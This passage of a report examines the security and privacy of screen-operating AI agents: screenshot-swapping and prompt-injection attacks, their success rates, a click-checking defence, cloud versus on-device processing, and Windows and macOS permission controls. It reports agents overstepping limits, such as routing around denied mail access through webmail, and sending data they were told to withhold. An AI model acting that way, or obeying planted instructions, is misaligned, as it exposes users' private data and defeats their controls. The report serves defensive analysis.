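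Doubao also opened counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail when asked for the real apps. According to Zou and colleagues, it identified apps by things like their icons and names, without checking the digital signature that shows who made them. An attacker with a counterfeit Gmail app could therefore see what the user asks the agent to type into Gmail, without breaking into the real app.

### Clicking a button the model didn't choose

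An agent can also serve an attacker without following any hostile instruction. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes visual confused deputy events, in which the model uses a screenshot to choose where to click, but the element at those coordinates on the real screen is not the one it meant to click.

An agent can click the wrong button because the model misjudges the button's position, because the screen changes between the screenshot and the click, or because someone has altered the screenshot. Ordinary access rules don't help, since coordinates such as (450, 320) don't identify the intended button.

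Liu and colleagues demonstrated an attack that alters screenshots, using a mock dashboard for a company's security team. They assumed that an attacker had compromised the program that passes screenshots to the model. In the screenshot, the program swapped the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and the restricted "Admin: Reset Credentials". The model clicked what looked like "Acknowledge Alert", and the dashboard opened the dialog for resetting credentials.

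This is a single demonstration, and it assumes the attacker already has a lot of access. The same program also carries out the model's clicks, so an attacker who controls it could press the restricted button without deceiving the model. The swap mainly helps hide the attack, because the logs would show a model that chose the right button and missed. A web page can attempt something similar without controlling the agent's software. Jones and colleagues describe pages that use overlays or late-loading buttons to change what is under the agent's click.

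Liu and colleagues propose a defence in which a separate program, the checker, examines every click before it happens. It compares the part of the screen around the click with images of permitted and forbidden buttons, and the model's written reasoning with examples of acceptable and unacceptable intentions. In the basic design, the checker blocks the click if either comparison suggests danger. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, which is negligible next to the time the model takes to choose an action. To catch swapped buttons, the checker must get its own image of the real screen, since the compromised program could give it the altered one.

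The researchers tested the checker on 260 screenshots from professional software, with one correct click and three wrong ones for each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the 780 wrong clicks, missing about 98, and allowed 88.8% of the 260 correct ones, stopping about 29. If every correct click had an 88.8% chance of getting through, a 30-click task would finish without a false alarm about 3% of the time (0.888³⁰ ≈ 0.03). Many users interrupted in nearly every task would probably turn the checker off.

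The checker's performance also depends on the kind of button. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image comparison missed every dangerous click, because a "Send" button looks the same whatever it sends. Comparing the model's reasoning caught them all, but in these scenarios the reasoning openly stated the harmful purpose, such as sending stolen API keys. When Liu and colleagues drew the collection of examples from a different dataset, the checker blocked every harmless instruction in the test.

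This defence would probably help little with the restaurant errand. A hijacked agent presses the correct "Send" button, so there is no misplaced click to detect. The checker doesn't examine the text the agent types, so private email pasted into the reply would get through unless the model's reasoning revealed it. Liu and colleagues also note that the checker judges each click separately and can miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking clicks.

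### How often attacks succeed

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but to estimate the risk we also need to know how often the attack works and against which defences.

Zou and colleagues tested Doubao for this with tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents. Ten of the tasks contained instructions planted in the content the agent had to process. The standard version of Doubao and the more powerful Pro version both resisted all ten. But ten tasks are too few to show that such attacks rarely succeed. If 25% of attacks succeeded, an agent would still resist ten independent attempts in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

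All the failures behind the study's headline attack success rates for Doubao, 42.2% for Standard and 40.0% for Pro, therefore came from the other 35 high-risk tasks, which tested ethics, privacy, bias and offensive content. The rates do not measure how often prompt injection succeeded. In one of these tasks, the user asked Doubao to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note saying not to include the passcode. Doubao sent the passcode anyway. This is the reverse of prompt injection, because Doubao ignored on-screen text that it should have followed.

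Zou and colleagues suspect that Doubao resisted the ten planted instructions because its makers had patched known attack patterns. As evidence, they cite a case where Doubao filled in the blanks in a memo about making an illegal drug at the user's request. But the memo wasn't written to redirect the agent, and the harmful request came from the user, so the example is weak evidence about prompt injection. The phishing email and the fake network notice are better evidence that Doubao can be misled by what it sees.

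AI developers run larger tests and report them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Superalign, a personal website, republishes Anthropic's results, apparently for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a screen without additional safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With up to 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

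By these figures, repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. In that case, 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. Even 200 attempts reached only 78.6%, so some situations were much harder to attack than others.

In a constrained coding test where the agent used terminal tools, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. This fits the idea that agents are easier to hijack when they work through a screen, but the two tests also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the screen.

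Newer models have probably improved on these numbers. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But on tests of computer-use safety, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so progress is less clear for agents that operate a screen. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, resistance to injected instructions improved again in the next version.

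Some of the other safety results in these reports concern attacks by the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get a model to break its own rules. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as the company's recent models did. Neither result measures what happens when an honest user's agent comes across a hostile message. Training against jailbreaks may help in that case, but an attacker can plant an instruction to do something that would be acceptable if the user requested it, such as forwarding an email.

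Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker, because sending a message costs almost nothing. Suppose a planted instruction works on 0.5% of the agents that read it. The risk to one user from one message is low, but an attacker who reaches 100,000 agents can expect about 500 successes, and can then reword the message and send it again.

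## Screen contents processed on the device or in the cloud

To book the car, an OS-wide agent first takes a screenshot of the friend's chat. Even if no attacker has planted anything there, a model has to read this private conversation. That model may run on the user's device, on the AI company's ordinary servers, or in a cloud designed so that outsiders can check which software it runs.

### A model on the device

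If the model runs on the phone, the operating system copies the screen into memory, the model processes the image there, and the agent taps or types. The image stays on the phone, where the AI company can't read it, unless the agent's software uploads a copy. Other programs on the phone can read it only if they can also capture the screen. The agent's software can discard a screenshot after one step or save it for months.

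Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of its cloud design, argues that users control their own devices and researchers can inspect them. On-device processing also avoids a central store of everyone's data, so an attacker has to break into devices one at a time.

iPhone users can't easily tell which requests stay on the phone. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) reports, from reverse engineering Apple's software on iPhones and Macs, that a background program chooses between the local model and the cloud without telling the user, and that no setting restricts Apple's AI features to the local model. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a product manager confirms that employers can't impose this limit on the version 27 systems either, although administrators can turn off individual features. Users can check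 afterwards by exporting a report of the requests that left the device.

### The vendor's ordinary cloud

Desktop agents such as Claude and ChatGPT mainly process screenshots in the cloud. The program on the laptop encrypts each screenshot before sending it to the company's servers. The servers decrypt it so the model can read it, and from then on people and programs inside the company may be able to read it too.

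Apple describes two ways a screenshot sent to the cloud can leak by accident. A load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, may log thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. An administrator who backs up a server during an outage may also copy users' data. Apple has a reason to emphasize these risks because it is promoting an alternative, but both are realistic, and outside researchers would probably not notice either leak.

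Long tasks give the company more chances to keep a copy of the screen. If a 30-step task adds one screenshot per step and the program sends the whole history at every step, the servers receive 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 images, most of them repeats.

When an agent sends screen contents to the cloud, the company's policy determines how long it keeps them. According to TechYes (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumer chats by default, and Anthropic may keep Claude data for up to five years. Screenshots from an agent's task are part of the conversation, so the same rules probably apply to them unless the user has changed the settings or an employer has negotiated different terms.

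A court can require a company to keep data that its own policy would delete. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. AI Engineer reports that the order did not cover qualifying business services or customers with a "zero data retention" arrangement, and that the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

Google's larger Gemini models also run in its cloud. In early 2026, a test version of the Google app warned users that trained reviewers could see screenshots from Gemini's screen automation if the "Keep Activity" setting was on. Under its 2025 privacy terms for Gemini, Google kept saved activity for 18 months by default and conversations chosen for human review for up to three years. With saving turned off, it still kept chats for up to 72 hours. EFF, a digital rights group, found Google's and Apple's documentation unclear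 on how Gemini and Apple's AI features handle the text of incoming messages. The group thinks phones should process this text themselves.

ByteDance said after launching its Doubao phone in December 2025 that its cloud does not store users' screen contents. Outsiders can test only the phone, not the servers. Zou and colleagues observed what Doubao did without seeing inside it. Researchers could also measure how much data the phone uploads, which might show that images leave it. But neither method can show whether a server deletes an image after using it. To check that, outsiders would at least need to know what software the server runs.

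### A cloud whose software outsiders can inspect

*Private Cloud Compute* (PCC) is Apple's attempt to supply that evidence. It handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device. Suppose the user asks the new Siri to do something with the address on the screen. 9to5Mac quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, on the System Orchestrator, the software that coordinates such requests. It can use on-screen context as well as actions and personal content from apps. If Siri needs the cloud model, the request goes through these steps:

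1. The phone asks Apple's load balancer for a few suitable servers, called nodes.
2. Each node supplies an *attestation*, a signed statement from its security hardware that identifies the software it has loaded. The phone compares this with a public log, from which Apple can't remove an entry without detection. If there is no match, the phone doesn't send that node the request.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the chosen nodes can open it, then sends it through a relay that another company operates.
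4. A node decrypts the request, the model reads it and replies, and the node deletes the data. The node also changes its disk encryption keys at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

| Who handles the request | What they can see | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| The phone | The whole screen | A Siri history, until the user deletes it |
| The relay company | The phone's network address, but not the request | Apple's description doesn't specify |
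| Apple's load balancer | The type of model needed and a single-use token, but not the request or the user's identity | Apple may record the request's size, feature and duration |
| The PCC node | The screen contents sent with the request | Nothing after the reply, according to Apple |

The fourth step depends on software, because encryption can't make a server delete data it has processed. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested how much attestation proves about deletion. They studied an Apple service that authenticates photographs in PCC, but the same problem applies to screenshots. They built two small servers that returned identical processed photos. One also secretly saved a gradient, a set of numbers used in training a model. Both servers passed the same attestation and log checks across 27 photographs, and from the roughly 48 KB of saved data, Husain and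 Nguyen could reconstruct the 64 × 64-pixel image almost perfectly.

A 64 × 64 thumbnail is too small to show a readable chat. But a server that could save 48 KB could save the chat's text instead, because 48 KB can hold about 48,000 characters of plain English, far more than fits on a phone screen.

Husain and Nguyen used their own simulated servers and don't claim that Apple does anything like this. To do so, Apple would have to approve and publish software that secretly keeps data, and hope that nobody found the code. This is a much greater obstacle than a promise in a privacy policy, but searching the code is hard. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple publishes only part of the source code, and that researchers can't rebuild the published programs from it to check that they match.

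Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol, but found differences from Apple's description. For example, a "one-time" token, which shows that a device is authorized without identifying its owner, worked for two to five requests. The node that processes a request also receives enough information to link tokens to the same device. These faults don't let a stranger read a screenshot, but they show why outsiders' ability to test the system matters.

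Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a more serious flaw, found with research tools that Apple provides. The flaw let an attacker write files with full privileges on a node as it started up. Apple awarded $150,000 for the discovery. Apple also publishes a *SOC 3* report (2026) on its controls over how it sets up PCC nodes. The report is useful evidence about Apple's procedures, but it doesn't replace examining the software.

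Apple's cloud processing is also no longer confined to its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks, including those in which the model uses tools as an agent, would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Some of the tasks this report covers are therefore the most likely to be processed outside Apple's data centres. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices reject any other. It said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features*, a prompt asks for the user's permission before data for these tasks goes to Google Cloud.

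The promise to delete the request doesn't cover all related data. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, says the company may keep usage data, such as the type of request and whether it succeeded, for up to two years. Apple links this data to a random identifier that changes several times an hour. It also stores search queries made through Siri unless the user turns this off. If a signed-in user passes an image to ChatGPT through Siri, OpenAI's terms apply instead, and Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* says that OpenAI may log attachments and train on them.

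Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 (Clarke, 2025, *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI*). It protects Gemini requests only when Google sends them through it.

### What a phone can run

The best models don't fit in a phone's memory, although keeping every screenshot on the phone would be simpler. A chip can use a model's parameters, the numbers set by its training, quickly only when they are in working memory, which the phone's other apps also need. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a 3-billion-parameter model takes up 1.5 GB and a 20-billion-parameter model takes up 10 GB.

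These are the sizes of the two models that Apple announced for its devices in 2026. The device keeps the larger one in flash storage, where photos and apps are kept, and loads only 1 to 4 billion of its parameters for a given request. At four bits each, these take up 0.5 to 2 GB. Reading from flash is too slow to load different parameters for every word, so the device chooses them when it receives the prompt and only occasionally changes them. Even so, the larger model runs only on Apple's most capable devices.

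The Next Web (2026) reports that the cloud model behind the new Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters, 300 times as many as the phone model uses at once. Cloud models also often use only some of their parameters at a time, so the difference in computation is probably smaller.

Apple has compared its new phone and cloud models with their 2025 predecessors, but it hasn't published a direct comparison of the two. Leaving out ties, human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter phone model's text answers to its predecessor's about 66% of the time (45.6 / (45.6 + 23.3)), and the new standard cloud model's about 88% of the time (64.7 / (64.7 + 8.7)). For questions about images, the figures were about 61% and 80%. The cloud model improved more clearly, so the gap between the two may have widened, though the share of graders who prefer an answer doesn't show how much better it is.

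Operating a screen is harder than describing one. In 2025, Apple researchers built Ferret-UI Lite, a 3-billion-parameter model for operating screens on the device. It completed 28.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks and 19.8% of OSWorld's. The best screen-only cloud model in July 2025 had more than twice its success rate on OSWorld. The test conditions differed, and a phone model from 2026 might do much better.

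Some of Apple's own features have moved to the cloud. Dittmar and colleagues found that Image Playground, Apple's image generator, ran on the device in macOS 15.4, but summarising an email required PCC. By September 2026, Apple was sending Image Playground's requests to PCC as well.

Battery life is less of an obstacle for a single short task. If a phone's chip draws 5 watts and spends ten seconds on each of 30 steps, it uses about 0.42 watt-hours, or 3% of a 14 watt-hour battery. An agent working for an hour at the same power would use over a third of the battery, and the phone would also get hot and probably slow down.

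A phone can share the work with the cloud. Apple says its system tries to identify only the data the model needs, so in the restaurant errand the phone could send the address and leave out the rest of the chat. This works if the small local model can identify what matters. If it leaves out a later message that says "sorry, the other branch", the car goes to the wrong place. Zou and colleagues also describe how the phone's and the cloud's records of a task can stop matching, so that the agent acts on outdated information.

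### What local processing does not protect

A local model keeps the screenshot away from the AI company, but the agent still has to act in other companies' apps. The ride company receives the address. If the agent adds the clinic's name to its reply to the friend, the chat app sends the name whether a local or a cloud model wrote the message.

Data can also leave without anyone pressing "Send". *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let a Microsoft assistant send data out through an automatically loaded image. An attacker gets the assistant to display an image whose web address includes the private text, and the device sends that text to the attacker's server when it requests the image. The same attack could work on an assistant that uses a local model.

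Saved screenshots are another risk, even when they are processed on the device, as in Microsoft's Recall. The version Microsoft presented in May 2024 kept its snapshots, and a searchable database of the text in them, in the user's own folder, so malware running in the user's account could copy everything. Researchers soon showed how, and one published a tool that extracted the contents. Recall could take a snapshot every five seconds, or up to 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so a single theft could reveal months of someone's work and private life.

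Microsoft delayed the release and described a redesign in September 2024:

- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and the user can remove it from Windows.
- Recall encrypts the snapshots and the database, and the PC's security chip protects the keys.
- Only code in an *enclave*, an area of memory isolated from the rest of Windows, can use the keys.
- The user has to confirm their identity through Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, before viewing snapshots.
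- A filter tries to leave out passwords, card numbers and similar details, and users can exclude particular apps and websites.

Malware that copies Recall's files now gets only encrypted data, which fixes the worst fault in the first version. But malware that can capture the screen could still record Recall's results when the user views them. The filter for sensitive information can also miss private conversations that contain nothing resembling a password or card number.

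Encrypting Recall's screenshots doesn't protect the other people in the conversations it captures. The redesigned Recall still saved disappearing messages, and Signal has since blocked it from capturing Signal's Windows app. An agent that books a car can avoid most of this problem because it needs its screenshots for only a few minutes, whereas Recall has to keep them to be useful.

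## How Windows and macOS limit desktop agents

Encryption and local processing protect a screenshot after an agent has taken it, but an operating system can also limit what the agent sees and operates. Setting such limits is hard on a desktop, where a program can normally do anything the person who started it can do. Microsoft gives an agent its own user account. Apple leaves the agent in the user's account and is dividing the broad permissions that users can grant it into smaller ones. Most of these protections have reached users only as previews and test versions.

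### A separate account on Windows

Windows already keeps people who share a PC out of each other's documents by giving each of them a user account. Microsoft applies the same method to agents. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a help page last updated in December 2025, describes an *agent workspace* for Copilot Actions, the part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that clicks and types in other programs. Suppose a user asks it to rename the receipts in the Downloads folder:

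1. Someone with administrator rights must already have turned on "Experimental agentic features" in the Windows settings. The setting is off by default, and turning it on affects everyone who uses the PC.
2. Windows creates an account for the agent and starts a separate desktop session, where the agent can open programs while the user goes on working.
3. The agent requests access to the user's files, and Windows asks the user for consent.
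4. If the user agrees, the agent's account gains the right to read and change the folder. The change shows up in the folder's *access control list*, the record of which accounts may do what with it.

The consent in step 3 applies to six folders together: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but not for each folder. An agent that needs one receipt in Downloads therefore also gets access to the tax returns in Documents, and it can delete them. "Allow always" falls well short of Microsoft's own principles for agents, which call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound". Before a preview build in late 2025 added this prompt, turning on the main setting was enough to open the six folders to an agent that needed them.

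The agent's account can also read any folder open to every account on the PC, such as the public profile, and use any program installed for all users. An administrator can narrow this access by installing programs only for particular accounts.

The agent can't access the rest of the user's profile, which probably matters more than its access to the six folders. Browsers keep their cookies in the profile, outside those folders, so an agent that opens Chrome on its own desktop should be logged out of everything. This removes most of its ambient authority, but also much of its usefulness. For the restaurant errand, the user would first have to log in to the chat service and the ride company on the agent's desktop. The agent would then have two logged-in sessions, while an agent running in the user's own account might have 30.

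A separate account also makes it easier to work out who did what. Microsoft wants an agent's actions to be distinguishable from the user's, and wants Windows to check them against a tamper-evident log. A user who disputes an expensive ride could look up whether the agent's account was active at the time, although the ride company's server would still record only the user's session. Because the accounts are separate, people who shut down a PC during a Copilot task may see a warning that someone else is still using it.

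These limits don't make the model harder to fool, and Microsoft warns of prompt injection. A hijacked agent with access to Documents and the web could upload any file in that folder, so the account only limits how much data is exposed.

### Execution Containers

In June 2026, Microsoft, in *Windows platform security for AI agents*, announced Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, a toolkit for developers who build agents. The developer writes a policy that lists what the agent may use, such as certain files and network addresses, and Windows enforces the policy while the agent runs. Microsoft plans several strengths of isolation under one kind of policy:

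| Form of isolation | How it confines the agent | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Blocks files and network domains outside the policy | Early preview due within weeks |
| Session isolation | Separate account, with no access to the user's desktop, clipboard or input devices | Early preview due within weeks, for non-interactive sessions only |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine that the PC's hardware helps to isolate | Planned |
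| Linux containers | Isolation for agents built on Linux tools | Planned |
| Windows 365 for Agents | A whole separate PC in Microsoft's cloud | On sale, with MXC support planned |

Process isolation suits agents that write and run code. For example, a policy might confine a coding agent to one project folder and one download site. If a comment hidden in a downloaded file then leads the agent to run a script that copies the user's SSH keys, Windows should block the script from reading them, regardless of the model's output. GitHub has adopted process isolation for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant.

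An OS-wide agent needs windows to click on, so session isolation is the closer match. It is meant to stop an agent from injecting input into the user's programs or reading the user's clipboard. But the initial release supports only non-interactive sessions, which probably means an agent can run programs there but can't operate their windows. If so, MXC was at first more useful to coding agents than to agents that work through the screen. The agent workspace provides a desktop, but in December 2025 Microsoft offered it only to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows.

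MXC also depends on developers choosing to use it. OpenClaw already runs on it, Nvidia has built its OpenShell software on it, and OpenAI says it's working with Microsoft to combine it with Codex. An agent that doesn't use MXC has the same permissions as the user who starts it and, like other ordinary Windows programs, can capture the screen and send clicks to other programs. Employers can require agents to run in MXC isolation through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers, but home users depend on the agent's maker to adopt it.

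### Full Disk Access and a single switch on the Mac

macOS already had a system of permissions when agents arrived, but two of its permissions were extremely broad. One was Full Disk Access, which Meta's Muse needed to read the Messages database. The other let a program control the Mac. In macOS 27.2 it was a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access". Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes Apple's description of what the switch allowed, which included sending email, recording the screen, monitoring the keyboard and controlling any app. A small utility that arranges windows on the screen and an AI agent that reads the user's mail could both need the same switch.

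Apple added prompts for this permission only in August 2026, in the fifth beta of macOS 27. In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*, a post on a forum for Mac administrators, dmccluskey (2026) complained that there seemed to be no way to manage the prompts. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that the configuration profiles employers had used to grant Accessibility access stopped working for that purpose in macOS 27.0. A newer management setting replaces them.

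Apple closed some gaps in macOS 27. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that Apple moved the database of privacy permissions so that malicious software with Full Disk Access can no longer alter the user's privacy settings. macOS also began to protect the data folders of selected apps, including Firefox, whose profile folder became unreadable from Terminal. This matters for agents that work through typed commands, because a Firefox profile contains the user's cookies. The protection doesn't help if the agent may operate Firefox itself, since the browser is already logged in.

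On 2 October 2026, a few days after the dispute over whether Meta's Muse had read a journalist's messages, Apple announced further controls on Full Disk Access. In the notice, reproduced in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026), Apple wrote that some developers were using this access in ways that exposed mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it, and that the risk would grow as agents became more autonomous. Apple wanted users to be able to grant such access in future only through "very explicit user action".

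A month later, Apple warned investors in its annual report that agents could act outside their approved access and complete transactions that users can't easily undo, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *苹果警告：AI智能体行为或难以预测* (2026) that Apple also said its ability to supervise and control other companies' agents may be limited. Herrera's *Apple warns rogue AI agents could ‘conceal’ and ‘manipulate’* (2026) quotes two of the filing's stronger words in its title. Companies list risks in such reports partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence of how often agents misbehave. But the admission about limited control fits the Mac well, because a Mac user can grant another company's agent almost any permission.

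### What changes in macOS 27.3

Apple added the new controls in the second beta of macOS 27.3 on 16 November, splitting "Device Control and Data Access" in two. "Accessibility" is now only for assistive software such as screen readers, whose developers can apply to Apple for an *entitlement*, a special right attached to their app. "System & App Protection Override" is for agents and all other software that controls other programs.

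With the override, users can choose which apps a program may control. For example, a user can give an app access to Mail but not Messages (Chance Miller of 9to5Mac, quoted by Hackett). Users can also make the program ask each time it needs access. According to the Apple support document quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026), a program allowed to bypass the protections altogether can see every window, including those in the background, and record every keystroke.

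Full Disk Access still exists, but Apple has made it laborious to grant. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, goes through the steps:

1. The user clicks a "+" button in the settings and finds the app on the disk. Before, an app that had tried to open a protected folder was usually on the list already, and the user only had to flip a switch.
2. macOS offers "Choose Folders" as the default button. A user who wants to grant everything has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
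3. The user clicks a separate red "OK" button for each type of data that the app could reach.
4. The user clicks "Turn On Full Disk Access", enters a password and clicks "Modify Settings".

With five types of data, this would take 11 separate actions. Afterwards, a red stop sign stays next to the app in the settings. The menu bar lists the apps that have Full Disk Access and shows another item when one app is controlling another.

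Pogorelec reports that early testers found no way to dismiss the control indicator, and that one of them called it "super annoying" for window managers and other apps already approved. Viticci mentions a typed command that apparently turns it off. If the indicator is on all day because of a window manager, a user is less likely to notice when an agent starts operating Mail.

The third beta, in early December, added *Private Folders*. *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026) describes the prompt macOS shows when an app tries to open the protected folder that holds the user's email. The prompt gives the number of emails in the folder and the age of the oldest, and warns that the app will be able to read, change, delete and export them all, and access future messages. Network drives and removable disks have their own prompts, so a single approval no longer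 grants access to everything.

The 27.3 release was still in beta in early December, and Neto notes that Private Folders could change before the final version. Until Apple releases it, Mac users have the single switch and the old form of Full Disk Access.

### Separate identity or narrower grants

On a Mac with the new controls, a user who delegates the restaurant errand lets the agent control Messages, to read the friend's address, and Safari, to book the car. The agent can't operate Mail or Notes, but it can read every conversation in Messages. macOS treats Safari as one app, however many accounts are open in it, so the agent can also use every site where the user is logged in, perhaps including the bank and a webmail account. If webmail is included, the agent can read email there without access to Mail.

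In a Windows agent workspace, the agent's browser starts without any logins. The user logs in only to the two services the agent needs, so the agent cannot access the user's bank account. The errand requires none of the user's files, so the user can refuse access to the six folders.

Windows limits an agent's access to online accounts more tightly than macOS does, because the agent has a separate identity. macOS gives the user finer control over files, because they can allow access to the email folder but not the message history, while the Windows setting allows access to all six folders or none.

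| | Separate account on Windows | Narrower grants in macOS 27.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's logins | Absent until the user logs in on the agent's desktop | Available in every app the agent may control |
| Smallest grant the user can make | Six folders together | One app or one protected folder |
| Trace of the agent's actions | Activity under the agent's account | An indicator in the menu bar while the agent is in control |
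| Who has to adopt it | The agent's maker | Nobody beyond the user, though an agent may fail if it expects full access |

On a Mac, an agent started as a command in Terminal gets Terminal's permissions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) calls this link the "attribution chain" and says it's why many people prefer to give Terminal Full Disk Access. A user who runs two coding agents in Terminal can't give only one of them access to the mail folder, and access granted to Terminal years ago for a search tool applies to both. On Windows, each agent in a workspace has its own account and permissions.

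An agent can also use one of Apple's two kinds of permission to get around the refusal of the other. An agent denied access to the Messages folder can still scroll through the conversations if it is allowed to control the Messages app, so a user who wants to keep them private has to refuse both.

The two approaches are compatible. MXC's process isolation already resembles Apple's method, because it keeps the agent in the user's environment under a list of restrictions. A Mac user can also run an agent in a second account, but has to create the account by hand and set up its apps and logins again, which is a lot of work for a small task such as making a dinner reservation.

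### Limits that agents' makers set themselves

Agent makers add their own restrictions to the operating system's. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's software enforces lists of approved apps for Claude and Codex. With the override in macOS 27.3, if the user had granted Claude control of Mail alone, macOS should also refuse its clicks in Chrome, even if Anthropic's software allowed them.

An agent's maker can draw distinctions that an operating system can't. macOS can detect that an agent is controlling Mail, but not whether the next click will archive a newsletter or send a contract. The agent's software has the request, the screenshot and the proposed action, so it can ask for confirmation before a payment but not before a scroll. Muse's Sentinel component works this way. Muse also offers read-only access to a service, an option that the macOS 27.3 betas lack.

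How well such a limit works depends on which part of the software enforces it. If the model controls when the user is asked to confirm an action, a message that manipulates the model can also prevent that request, as Jones and colleagues found. A check outside the model, such as OpenAI's Auto-review, is harder to bypass this way. But the user still relies on the company whose product the limit is meant to restrain, and that company can loosen the limit in an update.

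Because the agent and the operating system set separate limits, a user who approves Mail in Claude's window may have to approve it again in the Mac's settings. Someone who sees the same question twice has less reason to read it the second time.

### What Mac developers object to

Many apps that use Full Disk Access are neither backup programs nor agents. Heer gives it to disk utilities, the design program Sketch and Terminal. Michael Tsai, who makes the spam filter SpamSieve, says that all but one of his apps use it because macOS offers no better way to do their job. As Tsai (2026) wrote in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, SpamSieve needs the user's mail and doesn't need their messages or browsing history, but it could only request access to all of them. He argued that this trained users badly, because a request from a dishonest app looks normal when many harmless apps need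 total access.

The November beta let users grant an app access to a single folder, but the app couldn't tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones it had been given. It had to show its own instructions and send the user to the settings. Apple's support document advises people who aren't sure what to choose to contact the app's developer. This is reasonable for an app like a spam filter, but it offers little protection if the developer is untrustworthy.

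Private Folders seems to partly answer this objection. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that apps can now request access to specific sensitive folders, which would let SpamSieve ask for mail alone. But the feature doesn't offer the read-only permission Tsai also wants, so an agent that only needs to find an address in old emails can still delete them.

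Kevin Grant, another critic whom Tsai quotes, doubts that developers will cope with every possible combination of permissions. If a user can allow or refuse access to each of five protected folders, an app can face 2⁵ = 32 different situations. Agents may handle this worse than ordinary apps. A spam filter without access to mail doesn't work, but agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often forced their way around obstacles. If denied access to the mail folder, an agent might open webmail in the browser instead, without intending to deceive.

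Tsai also questions how reliably macOS tracks permissions. His customers report that some apps have a permission but don't appear in the permissions list, and that adding an app to the list sometimes has no effect. Resetting the records sometimes helps, but in the worst cases users have had to turn off a core security feature or reinstall macOS. If the list is wrong, a user can't rely on it to check what an agent can access.

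Other reactions were favourable. Gruber, who had worried in October that Apple would go too far, wrote in November that the changes give users more control. Viticci thinks they could help other companies' agents, because people who distrust Meta or OpenAI can now confine an agent to a few folders. He adds that Siri has comparable access without these prompts.

### Whether people read the prompts

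All of Apple's controls, and the consent prompts in Windows, rely on the user to read a question and answer it thoughtfully. Writers who doubt that users do this argue from experience and offer no measurements. Gruber, who makes the most detailed case, puts the number of Mac users at around 150 million and thinks most have little technical knowledge. He says many also use an iPhone, where an app like Muse can't read their email or iMessages even if they agree to every request. He argues that they bring the habit of saying yes to the Mac and assume that Apple would never let them approve anything dangerous. Gruber asked Apple's shop staff whether they were seeing such customers, so he was still looking for evidence himself.

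While testing macOS Sequoia in 2024, Apple made users reconfirm weekly that an app could record the screen. According to iDrop News' *Is macOS Sequoia’s Privacy Focus Becoming Overbearing?*, the journalist Jason Snell warned of "dialog fatigue", in which people agree just to make a window go away. Apple changed the interval to a month.

There is reason to doubt the "ask every time" options in Windows and macOS. If an agent ran ten errands a day and each involved two apps, the user would see 20 prompts a day, or about 600 a month, nearly all for harmless requests. Few people would read the 600th as carefully as the first. Users would probably think harder about a single grant to two apps, although it lasts longer and covers errands they haven't yet imagined.

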